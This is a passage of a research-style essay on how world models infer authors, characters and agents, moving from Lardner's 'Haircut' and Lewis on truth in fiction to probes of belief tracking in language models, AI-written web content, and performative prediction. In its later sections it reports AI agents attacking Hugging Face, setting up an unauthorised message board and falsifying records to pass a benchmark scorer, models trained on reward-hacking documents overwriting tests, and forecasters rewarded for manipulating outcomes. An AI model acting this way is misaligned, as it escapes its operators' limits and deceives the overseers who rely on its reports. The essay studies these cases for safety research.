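$A$ stands for the author's beliefs and desires, and $V$ stands for the work's values and intended effects, which together are roughly the implied author. Given $V$, the author chooses a narrator $N$ and characters $C$, who have their own beliefs and desires. The characters' actions produce the events $E$, and the narrator tells some of these events in the words $U$. Real authors often work in a different order, for example by starting from an ending and inventing characters to bring it about.

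The events depend on $V$ as well as on the characters, because an author can decide what happens. In a factual report this factor would be just $p(E \mid C)$, because a journalist's aims affect what goes into an article but usually not what happened.

### One shot, two explanations

No character's motives explain two coincidences in "Haircut". Jim's usual companion is out of town, so Jim takes Paul along. Doc is the coroner only because the last one died of flu. Lardner needed Jim alone in a boat with Paul, and then needed someone sympathetic to Paul to rule on the death.

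Paul's offer to go shooting is different, because he had told Doc he would never have anything more to do with Jim. Shen lists five ways in which readers resolve such oddities, taken from the work of Tamar Yacobi. Readers can attribute them to a mistake by the author, a convention of the genre, the rules of the fictional world, the artistic purpose of the work, or an unreliable narrator. A mistake is unlikely here, since Doc points out the contradiction. Revenge explains why Paul makes the offer, and the plot's need for a death explains why Lardner wrote it. These explanations can both be right, because an author who needs a death can also give the killer a motive.

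Even so, the plot changes what the death is evidence for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police officer in the town starts with a 10% probability that Paul meant to kill Jim. The chance of a fatal shot that morning was 50% if he did and 0.1% if he didn't. The death then raises the officer's probability of murder to 98%. But a reader who assumes that Lardner had already decided to kill Jim stays at 10%, because Jim would have died whether or not Paul meant to kill him.

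The reader learns more from details that the plot didn't require. Suppose an author who had revenge in mind would mention Paul's vow with probability 60%, and one who had an accident in mind would mention it with probability 5%. The vow then raises the probability of revenge to 57%. Doc also says he told Paul that anyone who would do such a thing should not be allowed to live. If that remark is ten times as likely in a story about revenge as in one about an accident, the probability rises to 93%. If Paul had instead been fond of Jim throughout and shot him without explanation, a reader would have put more weight on the possibility that the author just needed an ending.

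Whitey sees only a careless loan of a gun, even though he has also heard about the vow and the remark. We would expect him to reason like the police officer, because he lives in the town.

### What is true in a story

Readers take many things to be true in a story that the narrator never mentions. In *Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is true in a fiction if it is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which someone tells the story as known fact. Whitey never says that Jim had lungs, but Jim had them in all of those worlds.

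Lewis also gave a version that starts from the beliefs of the community where the story originated. Imagine an old tale, from a time when people blamed malaria on night air, about a traveller who catches it after sleeping by an open window. A mosquito infected the traveller if we start from our world, but the night air did if we start from the beliefs of the time. A world model that has to predict the next chapter should start from the beliefs of the time, because the author will write what follows from their own beliefs. Badura and Berto develop this version in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* by treating truth in fiction as a make-believe revision of beliefs.

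Sometimes only the author's mind explains the words. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Watson's single war wound is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. A lapse by Conan Doyle explains this better than any fact about Watson.

According to *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983), a storyteller normally pretends to be passing on facts. One exception is a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is the best at everything. Dave is lying in the song, and his lies form a second fiction in which the boasts are true. Lewis could not say how pretending to be Dave pretending to tell the truth differs from pretending to be Dave telling the truth. A generative model can at least represent the difference by making Dave's words depend on his wish to impress rather than on what he can do. The boasts should then keep growing whatever his skills, as they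 do in the song. This helps predict the next verse, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question of what pretending to pretend consists in.

### Other borrowed voices

The same scheme covers many texts that aren't fiction.

Each quoted speaker adds a layer. Lardner wrote that Whitey said that Doc said that Paul said he was finished with Jim. These are four nested communication acts, and only Lardner's writing took place in the real world. In a newspaper, all four might be real, and any of them could introduce an error.

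An ironic writer writes as a narrator who is never named. A colleague who writes "Wonderful, another Monday meeting" is briefly writing as someone who loves meetings, and expects readers who know the colleague's real opinion to notice. A model that has no information about the colleague may take the sentence literally.

When a ghostwriter writes a retired minister's memoir, the claims are mostly evidence about the minister, who may want to seem far-sighted. The style is mostly evidence about the ghostwriter, who chooses the jokes and the length of the sentences.

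Authors are harder to infer when they write a text together. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, a committee wrote the whole work, but each article had one author. Suppose instead that an A-type and a B-type author shared every article, tossing a coin to decide who wrote each proposition. If their two sets of beliefs were equally large and did not overlap, the articles would look exactly like those of an O-type author, who believes both sets. A model could then mistake contradictions between two consistent authors for the inconsistent beliefs of one.

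In role-play, one person keeps track of two sets of beliefs, their own and their character's. Someone playing a fantasy game may know from the map that a chest contains a trap, while their character doesn't. A fair player has the character open it. The character's greed explains the act within the game, and the player's wish to play fairly explains why they didn't act on what they knew.

### How language models track characters' beliefs

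To follow this, a model has to track what a character believes separately from what is true in the story. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this separation in Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and Zhu and colleagues use probes to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it.

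Many of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, indicated whether the statement was true. Most carried no information about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers indicated it with over 80% accuracy. Counting words could not explain this, because no single word is evidence for or against belief. Seeing the swap makes Noor believe one statement and disbelieve the other, and not seeing it does the reverse.

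Zhu and colleagues then pushed the model's state towards "Noor believes this, but it is false". Its accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while random pushes had no effect. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency to answer against the facts. That tendency can't explain the whole gain, because the share of stories in which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. On questions about what a character with a false belief would do, accuracy rose only from 30% to 41%.

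Later work found the same kind of representation in other models, but also found it fragile. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can separate beliefs in models that process images and video. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which representations of beliefs improved with model size and instruction tuning, but irrelevant changes to the prompt disturbed the representation of other people's beliefs much more than that of the facts. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on stories like Noor's from 32.5% to 46.7% by steering the model. They conclude that the improvement comes from emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning, because probes for perceiving emotions became more active. This is weak evidence, since that change may not have caused the improvement. In the two-option format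 that Zhu and colleagues used, 46.7% would also be below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Looking back for the coffee

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies the steps Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes to answer such questions. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

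The central operation, a lookback, works like a cloakroom ticket. The model stores one copy of a label beside a piece of information and carries another copy forward. When it needs the information, attention matches the two copies and fetches whatever is beside the first. The model answers the question in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
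2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to coffee's own label. This information is in place in layers 33–38 of the network.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their labels reach the last token. Attention finds the drink with matching labels and fetches that drink's label, "second". This is the binding lookback.
4. The last token holds this label in layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, the answer lookback uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

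To test this account, the researchers copied the model's state at the last token of another story into this one. The other story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, and its correct answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Copying the state after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which was wrong for both stories. The account predicts this error because the state copied at these layers contains only the label "first", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

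The model uses a third lookback to track what characters see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model attaches a visibility label to that sentence. At later tokens, the model uses this label to retrieve information about Carla, which lets it answer what Bob thinks is in the cup. Copying the model's internal state at this sentence from a story in which Bob could see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink.

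The surprising switch to beer is strong evidence for the first two lookbacks. These lookbacks are weaker evidence about beliefs, because without the visibility sentence the characters know only what they did themselves, and a record of who filled what is enough to track what they know. The visibility lookback is more relevant to beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues are less certain what information it fetches. They found similar mechanisms in two other models and in a second set of stories.

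### Belief as one frame among many

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models store both colours in the same way. A separate part of the model's state at the question, which they call a router, selects whether to read out Anna's colour or the true one. Inserting the router for beliefs into a question that models usually answered with the true colour always changed the answer to Anna's colour. Removing it from the open-weight model OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to zero.

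*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) found that the same kind of router also handles paintings, films, dreams, hypothetical situations and the past in three models of about 3 billion parameters. An intervention trained on one type of context averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 on the others, depending on the model, on a scale where 0 is a random intervention and 1 is full control.

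These models therefore seem to treat "Anna believes" much like "in the painting". This helps keep a story's layers apart, but it isn't enough to represent a mind, since a painting has contents but no desires. The tests covered only colours, not what Anna would do. In a related test on one of the models, an intervention always changed the colour the model reported, but never changed a conclusion it drew by applying a rule to that colour. A model might likewise report a character's belief correctly without using it to predict what the character does.

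### Could plot conventions do the work?

Someone who has read enough comic stories about bullies will expect Jim to come to a bad end, without needing a theory of what Paul or Doc believes. Perhaps a model could predict what most characters will do in the same way, from a stock of familiar plots, such as the detective finding the killer or the lovers making up.

For the broad course of a story, this is probably right. Conventions belong to $V$ in the nested model, and they often predict an ending better than the characters' plans do. They are much worse at predicting how the characters reach it. Doc wants to make Jim suffer but doesn't beat him up, because Julie would hear of it, realise that Doc knew about her humiliation, and feel even worse. Doc's beliefs about what Julie would come to believe explain why he holds off, whereas the convention predicts only that someone will take revenge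 on Jim.

Conventions also can't explain the results with Noor, because her two stories have the same genre and plot and differ only in whether she sees the swap, and therefore in what she believes. Similar pairs of longer stories would better test how far a model relies on plot. Researchers could change what a character knows in an early chapter and check whether the model's prediction for a later chapter also changes.

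### Taking a character for the author, or fiction for report

A model that took Whitey's views for Lardner's would conclude that Lardner found cruelty funny, and would predict his other writing poorly. It might also suspect a crime novelist of wanting to poison someone. Conversely, if an employee sent a manager a "short story" about a manager whose affair comes to light, a model that attributed the threat only to a character would miss the blackmail.

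Language models have had difficulty telling narrators from authors. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on first-person accounts from fiction and everyday life, and found the task very difficult even for models trained on labelled examples. Those models are now well out of date, so current ones may do much better.

Mistaking fiction for report distorts a model's picture of the world, because authors choose events for their effect. Someone who learned about English villages from detective novels would greatly overestimate the murder rate. Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues that a work's fictional status undermines the justification for believing what it states, unless something else restores it. Lewis describes one thing that might restore it, an understanding between author and readers that the story's general background will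 match the facts. A reader may then reasonably learn about barbershops from "Haircut", but not about a real shooting. Lewis points out that readers can still be misled if the author is mistaken or wants to deceive those who rely on the understanding.

The experiments with Anna's cup don't show whether models can avoid this mistake, because their text explicitly labels what is real and what someone believes. Most sentences in a novel have no such label. If a chapter appears online without its cover, a model has to infer that it is fiction from clues such as thoughts that no reporter could have known.

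## What changes when AI systems are among the agents?

A chapter that appears online without its cover may not have a human author. AI systems now write much of the text a world model has to explain. They also act in the events that records describe, and people write about them. All of this can happen in a single news story, as when a journalist uses a chatbot to draft an article about an AI agent that deleted a company's files, and quotes from the agent's log. The chatbot's training helps explain the article's wording, but not why the agent deleted the files or what the journalist thinks of AI.

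### How much of the web AI writes

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated range from a tenth to a half, largely because they count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful estimate, based on 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

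Detectors make too many mistakes for researchers simply to count the pages they flag. Visokay and colleagues ran a detector called Open Pangram on every page and another on the English ones. AI wrote very little of the web before 2022, so nearly all the older pages that a detector flags are false alarms. Texts of known origin show how much AI writing it misses. If a detector catches a share $s$ of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the true share of AI pages is

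$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages, and it catches 40% of AI-generated pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Then about 23% of all pages are AI-generated. The published estimate uses a more elaborate version of this correction, which lets error rates differ between languages and kinds of page.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from the same archive, but reports only the share that the detector flagged. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), that share was about 10% in July 2026 and over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. The higher figure may not hold for all new pages, because Pew could date only 10–15% of pages, and those were not a random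 sample. The marketing agency Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI has been the main author of about half of new articles since early 2025, though many now mix human and AI work.

The share also varies between sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 11.6% on the few hundred domains most central to the web's network of links, and 27.5% on the least central domains, such as small-business sites. A world model can therefore use a page's address as evidence of who wrote it.

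### Why it matters who wrote a sentence

Suppose the student who asked for two more days had typed "flu, half done, ask for Friday" into a chatbot. Andreas's model of text, in which an intention $I$ leads directly to an utterance $U$, then needs another step:

$$Q \sim p_{\text{prompt}}(\cdot \mid I), \qquad U \sim p_M(\cdot \mid Q)$$

The student's intention produces the prompt $Q$, and the AI model $M$ turns the prompt into an email. The request for Friday still comes from the student, but the tone comes mostly from the model.

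Suppose considerate students apologise for the trouble in 40% of the emails they write themselves, and other students in 5%. A chatbot adds an apology 60% of the time, whoever the student is. The lecturer initially thinks a student is 50% likely to be considerate. If the lecturer knows that the student wrote the email, an apology raises that probability to 89%. If half the students of each kind use a chatbot and the lecturer doesn't know whether this student did, an apology raises it to only 61%. If the lecturer knows that this student used one, it stays at 50%.

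Fine-tuning can make a chatbot's answers reflect the goals of whoever trained it. A shop might train its chatbot to recommend the shop's own brand of kettle. When a customer asks which kettle is best, the shop's choice of training data explains the answer, rather than the customer's wishes or the wording of the question. So the sentence "this one boils fastest" could be evidence of how a kettle performed in someone's kitchen, of what a seller told a chatbot to write, or of what a shop trained its chatbot to recommend.

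### Attributing a motive to AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

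As part of the evidence, AI analysts tagged every motive they found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. When they had to choose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

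These counts are weak evidence on their own. The investigators had little time to check the tags and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and METR found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. They warned newcomers not to look at the answers, and spent days trying to make their own answers seem legitimate. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched this check on, so the agents could have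 passed with the answers they already had. Their behaviour makes sense if they wanted to pass and had a false belief about the scorer, much as the hungry student's walk to the far parking spot made sense given a false belief about the Mexican truck.

A goal-free account would use rules such as "if a task can't be done, look for a way around it" and "join in with whatever the board is doing". The first rule fits how agents with impossible tasks behaved: they searched widely for ways to cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The second rule fits how agents behaved on the board, which was full of requests and assignments. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active there quickly joined the attack, often without a clear idea of how it would help them. According to one researcher, some of their training had rewarded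 collaboration with other agents. The rule about joining in is shorter than an explanation based on any motive and predicts this behavior about as well.

The rules don't explain as well why agents that had the right answers kept working. They would need additions to cover the warnings to newcomers, the study of the scorer and the attempts to falsify records, all of which follow from one desire and one belief. The best explanation probably uses a rule to explain who joined and a goal to explain what they worked on. To test this, researchers could tell new copies of the model that the scorer checks only the answer. If the goal explains their behaviour, they should submit the answer and stop. The investigators could not try this on the main model because they had no access to it.

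The agents' written reasoning is behaviour, so it has the weakness that Armstrong saw in people's statements about what they want. It is probably more candid here than most such statements, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it and the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at it. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

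### Do models of human minds transfer to AI agents?

The investigators could describe the agents using ordinary words such as "wants" and "believes". The agents bargained, apologised for mistakes and appealed to each other's sense of fairness. Much of what a world model learns from people therefore seems to transfer to AI agents, perhaps because these agents learned from human text too. But about 95% of the agents were copies of one model, which changes what an observer should infer from their behaviour.

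If 1,000 people had each read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check their methods, their agreement would be good evidence that it did. When copies of one model draw the same conclusion from the same paper, their agreement is closer to one reader's opinion repeated 1,000 times. If each independent report doubles the odds that a claim is true, reports from ten independent people multiply the odds by 1,024, while reports from ten copies that always agree only double them. The same applies to ten web pages that recommend a mattress if one model wrote them all.

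Copies may also cooperate differently. In large groups, people often leave costly work to others, but METR did not notice agents doing this. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some risked failing their tasks in experiments that could only benefit others. Shum and colleagues' "team-agent", which plans for a whole group as if it were one individual, fits this better than a model of separate, self-interested players. But agents still preferred work that helped with their own tasks, and recruiters sometimes had to pressure reluctant volunteers. One agent abandoned an experiment it had invented because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Shared weights therefore didn't give the agents a single shared goal. It is also unclear whether they cooperated because they were copies, since training to collaborate would explain it too.

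Memory is another difference. The agents ran in separate software environments that sometimes reset without warning. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so some agents saved notes there. Under Andreas's test, an agent's beliefs depend on what it has observed. To infer these agents' beliefs, an observer would have to know which observations came before the last reset and which notes the agent had read since. It may be simpler to treat the board as holding the beliefs. Some projects on the board also outlasted the agents that started them, and this kind of continuity made it worthwhile to model an institution as an agent. One agent passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct much of the work.

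One incident can't show how well models of humans transfer to AI agents in general. A better test would be to fit a model to people playing a game, then compare how well it predicts new people and AI agents in that game, with and without resets.

### Training on text about AI

A language model trained on text about AI may later have to predict what an AI assistant would do, and those predictions then become its own behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether the way texts portray AI affects that behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of millions of invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

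The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action went against what its developers or users wanted, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that action.

| Text about AI | Situations that the invented documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
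| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could partly mean that the model was less sure what an AI assistant would do. The rise also disappeared in situations that the documents did not cover. The fall to 6% with good examples in those situations is much harder to explain by chance or memorisation. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, so the model may have learned to recognise a tone that the well-behaved answers shared.

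All four models then went through the same chat training. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training included text about well-behaved AI. But the model whose training included text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. Bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them only towards the end of the first stage of training. The models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two actions is far simpler than real work.

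Anthropic's researchers had reported similar effects a year earlier in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Hu and colleagues trained models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat on its training objectives but gave no examples of cheating to copy. The models became more sycophantic and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. Later chat training removed the most serious behaviour but left slight effects.

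Records of real incidents could have similar effects. One of the agents that METR studied called the attack on Hugging Face malicious and refused to take part. In the LessWrong comments on the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader suggests training one model on a copy of it that names and honours this agent and another on a copy that doesn't, then comparing how the two models behave. Another reader expects any effect to be negligible.

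### When the predicted author is a future AI

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider what would happen if people asked a very capable predictor for text from the future. They compare the process that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world. The predictor treats a prompt as words the camera has recorded, and infers what sort of world would have produced them. Someone who wants excellent research might therefore give it the title of an excellent paper and let it predict the rest.

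An AI author may be the best explanation for an excellent paper. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from human players, while by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving the problem of AI alignment within a year, and a 1 in 2,000 chance to a malign superintelligence existing by then and publishing a fake solution. If a user asks for a paper announcing a solution, the predictor should assign 83% probability to the malign author, and may write what such an author would write to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if no such AI exists and the predictor isn't superintelligent itself.

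GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", which Hubinger and colleagues cite as an early sign. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to mention AI. But the prior probability that a text has an AI author has since risen a great deal, because about a quarter of web pages now contain AI text.

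A user could try to rule out AI authors by describing a world without powerful AI, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. However, a prompt only supplies observations, and an existing superintelligence could fake them. If the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such a fake, then a fake becomes a more likely explanation than real events that are rarer than that. Training only on older text lowers this probability, since powerful AI was less likely to exist then, but it gives up recent data. If the predictor was already trained on recent text, it may treat a prompt that describes a different past as fiction.

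Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the data, hoping the predictor learns never to predict an AI author. But any AI text that remains trains it to predict AI authors. If 24% of a billion pages contain AI text, a filter that catches 99% of those pages still leaves 2.4 million. A malign AI could also persuade people to write on its behalf.

Splitting a project into small parts makes each part more plausible as human work, but users can't include the results in later prompts, because a year of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. Each request also adds its own risk that the predicted author is malign, unless the risks are correlated. Asking the predictor which prompts are safe only helps if its answer is trustworthy. Proof checkers can verify mathematics and some software regardless of who wrote it, but they can't check whether advice is good.

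Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompts might safely produce work as good as the best people could do, but not better. Even that depends on people remaining the most likely authors of such work. As AI systems write more of it, safety depends increasingly on how the predictor models AI authors.

Another of their proposals is to describe a world whose developers build AI by safe methods. This requires knowing which methods are safe, and if the predictor gives a method no chance of working, it will treat a report of the method's success as evidence of error or manipulation. Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a predictor's training data can also change what it predicts. But if those documents describe AI as safer than it is, the predictor's text becomes less dangerous only because its forecasts of AI are less accurate.

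## What does a world model have to assume about itself?

The AI systems that a world model has to explain may include the world model itself. Its developers publish papers about it, journalists report on it, and people act on its answers. Once a central bank publishes a system's forecasts, later data about banks partly reflect the effects of those forecasts.

Suppose the central bank publishes a weekly estimate of the risk that a certain bank's customers will all withdraw their money at once. If the estimate is 50% or more, customers panic and the true risk becomes 90%. If it is lower, they stay calm and the true risk is 10%. An estimate of either 10% or 90% is therefore accurate once published. Any other estimate is inaccurate, since publishing 30% leads to a risk of 10% and publishing 60% leads to a risk of 90%. The central bank can't work out which of the two accurate estimates to publish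 by collecting more data about the bank's loans and reserves.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a lender that considers a borrower risky charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using model $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a measure of error. A model is performatively stable if

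$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

This means that no other model would fit the data this model brings about any better. Such a model is a fixed point of retraining, because training it again on that data leaves it unchanged. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 30% leads to an actual risk of 10%, so retraining moves it to 10%, where it stays. A forecast that starts at 60% ends up at 90%.

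According to a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining converges on a single stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. The bank example does not meet the sensitivity condition, because moving the forecast from 49% to 50% raises the risk by 80 percentage points.

Some situations have no fixed point. Suppose the government rescues a second bank only when the published risk is 50% or more, and a rescue cuts the true risk from 90% to 10%. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 10% and 90% forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes choosing at random among several models, which works however the world responds. The central bank could publish 49% in half of all weeks and 50% in the others. The risk would average 50%, so no single forecast would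 fit the resulting data noticeably better. But the forecasts would be right only on average, and each week's figure would be wrong by about 40 points.

### When accuracy rewards manipulation

A stable model doesn't always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is accurate, because publishing it makes the true probability 75%. A forecast of 83% makes the true probability only 77%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

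Forecasters are often paid by a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting what they believe, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the report can affect the outcome, the best-scoring report generally differs from the forecaster's belief. In the paper's simulations, the error was often greater than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to a fixed point, which is a report that matches the forecaster's belief after it has been made. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

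Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. If a panic made the first bank's risk 98% instead of 90%, a forecast of 98% would have an expected squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. A system trained to minimise the error of its published forecasts would therefore do better by causing the panic.

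### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) removes this incentive with a "counterfactual Oracle". Occasionally, a random event hides the system's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores the answer against what happened. The system gets no reward when people see its answer, so it does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

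One test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 for this company would have come true, but training did not steer the network toward it.

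This kind of error can be useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies. If the second bank would have a 90% risk without a forecast, the system publishes 90%, the government steps in, and the risk falls to 10%. But the approach can still cause harm. If the first bank would have a 60% risk without a forecast, publishing 60% sets off the panic, even though the system has no incentive to cause it.

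### Forecasting what each answer would do

People usually consult a forecaster to decide what to do, so a forecast that assumes nobody will read it may not match what happens once they act on it. A predictor that ignored its own existence altogether would make further mistakes, such as leaving its data centre out of a forecast of electricity demand.

Fornasiere and colleagues accept in their overview of the Scientist AI that ignoring the effects of a predictor's answers risks systematic error. But a predictor that accounts for those effects may have an incentive to choose answers that make themselves true. They therefore propose asking the predictor, during training, only questions of the form "what would happen if you were to output $q$?", for many values of $q$. Since the question fixes $q$, the predictor can't improve its score by choosing a convenient one. It also doesn't have to assume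 that it doesn't exist, so the data centre stays in the forecast.

The 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues makes this precise by treating the released answer $\widetilde{Q}$ as an intervention. The notation $\mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}=q)$ means that something outside the causal story sets the answer to $q$. This differs from learning that the answer was $q$. If a careful forecaster publishes 90%, that suggests the bank was already in trouble, but setting the figure to 90% reveals nothing about the past and changes only what happens next. A released answer $q$ to question $y$ in context $x$ is consistent if

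$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

For the first bank, the Predictor $Q$ would report a risk of 10% if the central bank publishes 10% or 30%, and 90% if it publishes 60% or 90%. Only 10% and 90% pass the test. Ordinary code outside the Predictor then chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as which answer leads to less harm. If no answer passes, the code can pick one that comes close. No answer passes for the second bank, and the best the code can do is publish about 50%, which is wrong by 40 points.

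The earlier overview suggests choosing an answer without considering its consequences, for example by picking the least committal answer about the future. That rule can't decide between 10% and 90%, which are equally far from certainty. Preferring the answer that avoids a bank run expresses a preference about the world, but people can read that preference in the code and change it.

Accuracy leaves even more freedom in another of Bengio and colleagues' examples. A counter moves one step right with whatever probability the system publishes, as long as this is between 25% and 75%, and otherwise moves left. Every forecast in that range is correct. The system could therefore steer the counter to a target without ever being wrong, by publishing 75% when the counter is to the left of the target and 25% when it is to the right. Bengio and colleagues require training to treat equally likely futures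 alike. A system with that symmetry can't steer towards a target on one side of the starting point, though they acknowledge it could still steer towards the starting point itself.

They also keep the consequences of released answers out of the training run that produced the system, though later runs may include them as ordinary records. This slows the feedback but doesn't end it. If the central bank keeps publishing 10%, later datasets will contain many calm weeks, and a model that ignores the effect of the published figure would infer that the bank is sound. Representing the figure as a cause could let the model learn why customers stayed calm.

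The main weakness is a lack of evidence, because nobody observes what a forecast of 90% would have done in a week when the central bank published 10%. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes, and the Predictor could also learn from people's past warnings. Fornasiere and colleagues' overview still describes accurately predicting what a different forecast would have done as an open problem.

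### Three beliefs about itself

A predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers might hold any of three hypotheses:

1. A forecasting system of this kind exists and people use it.
2. It is that system.
3. That system has goals.

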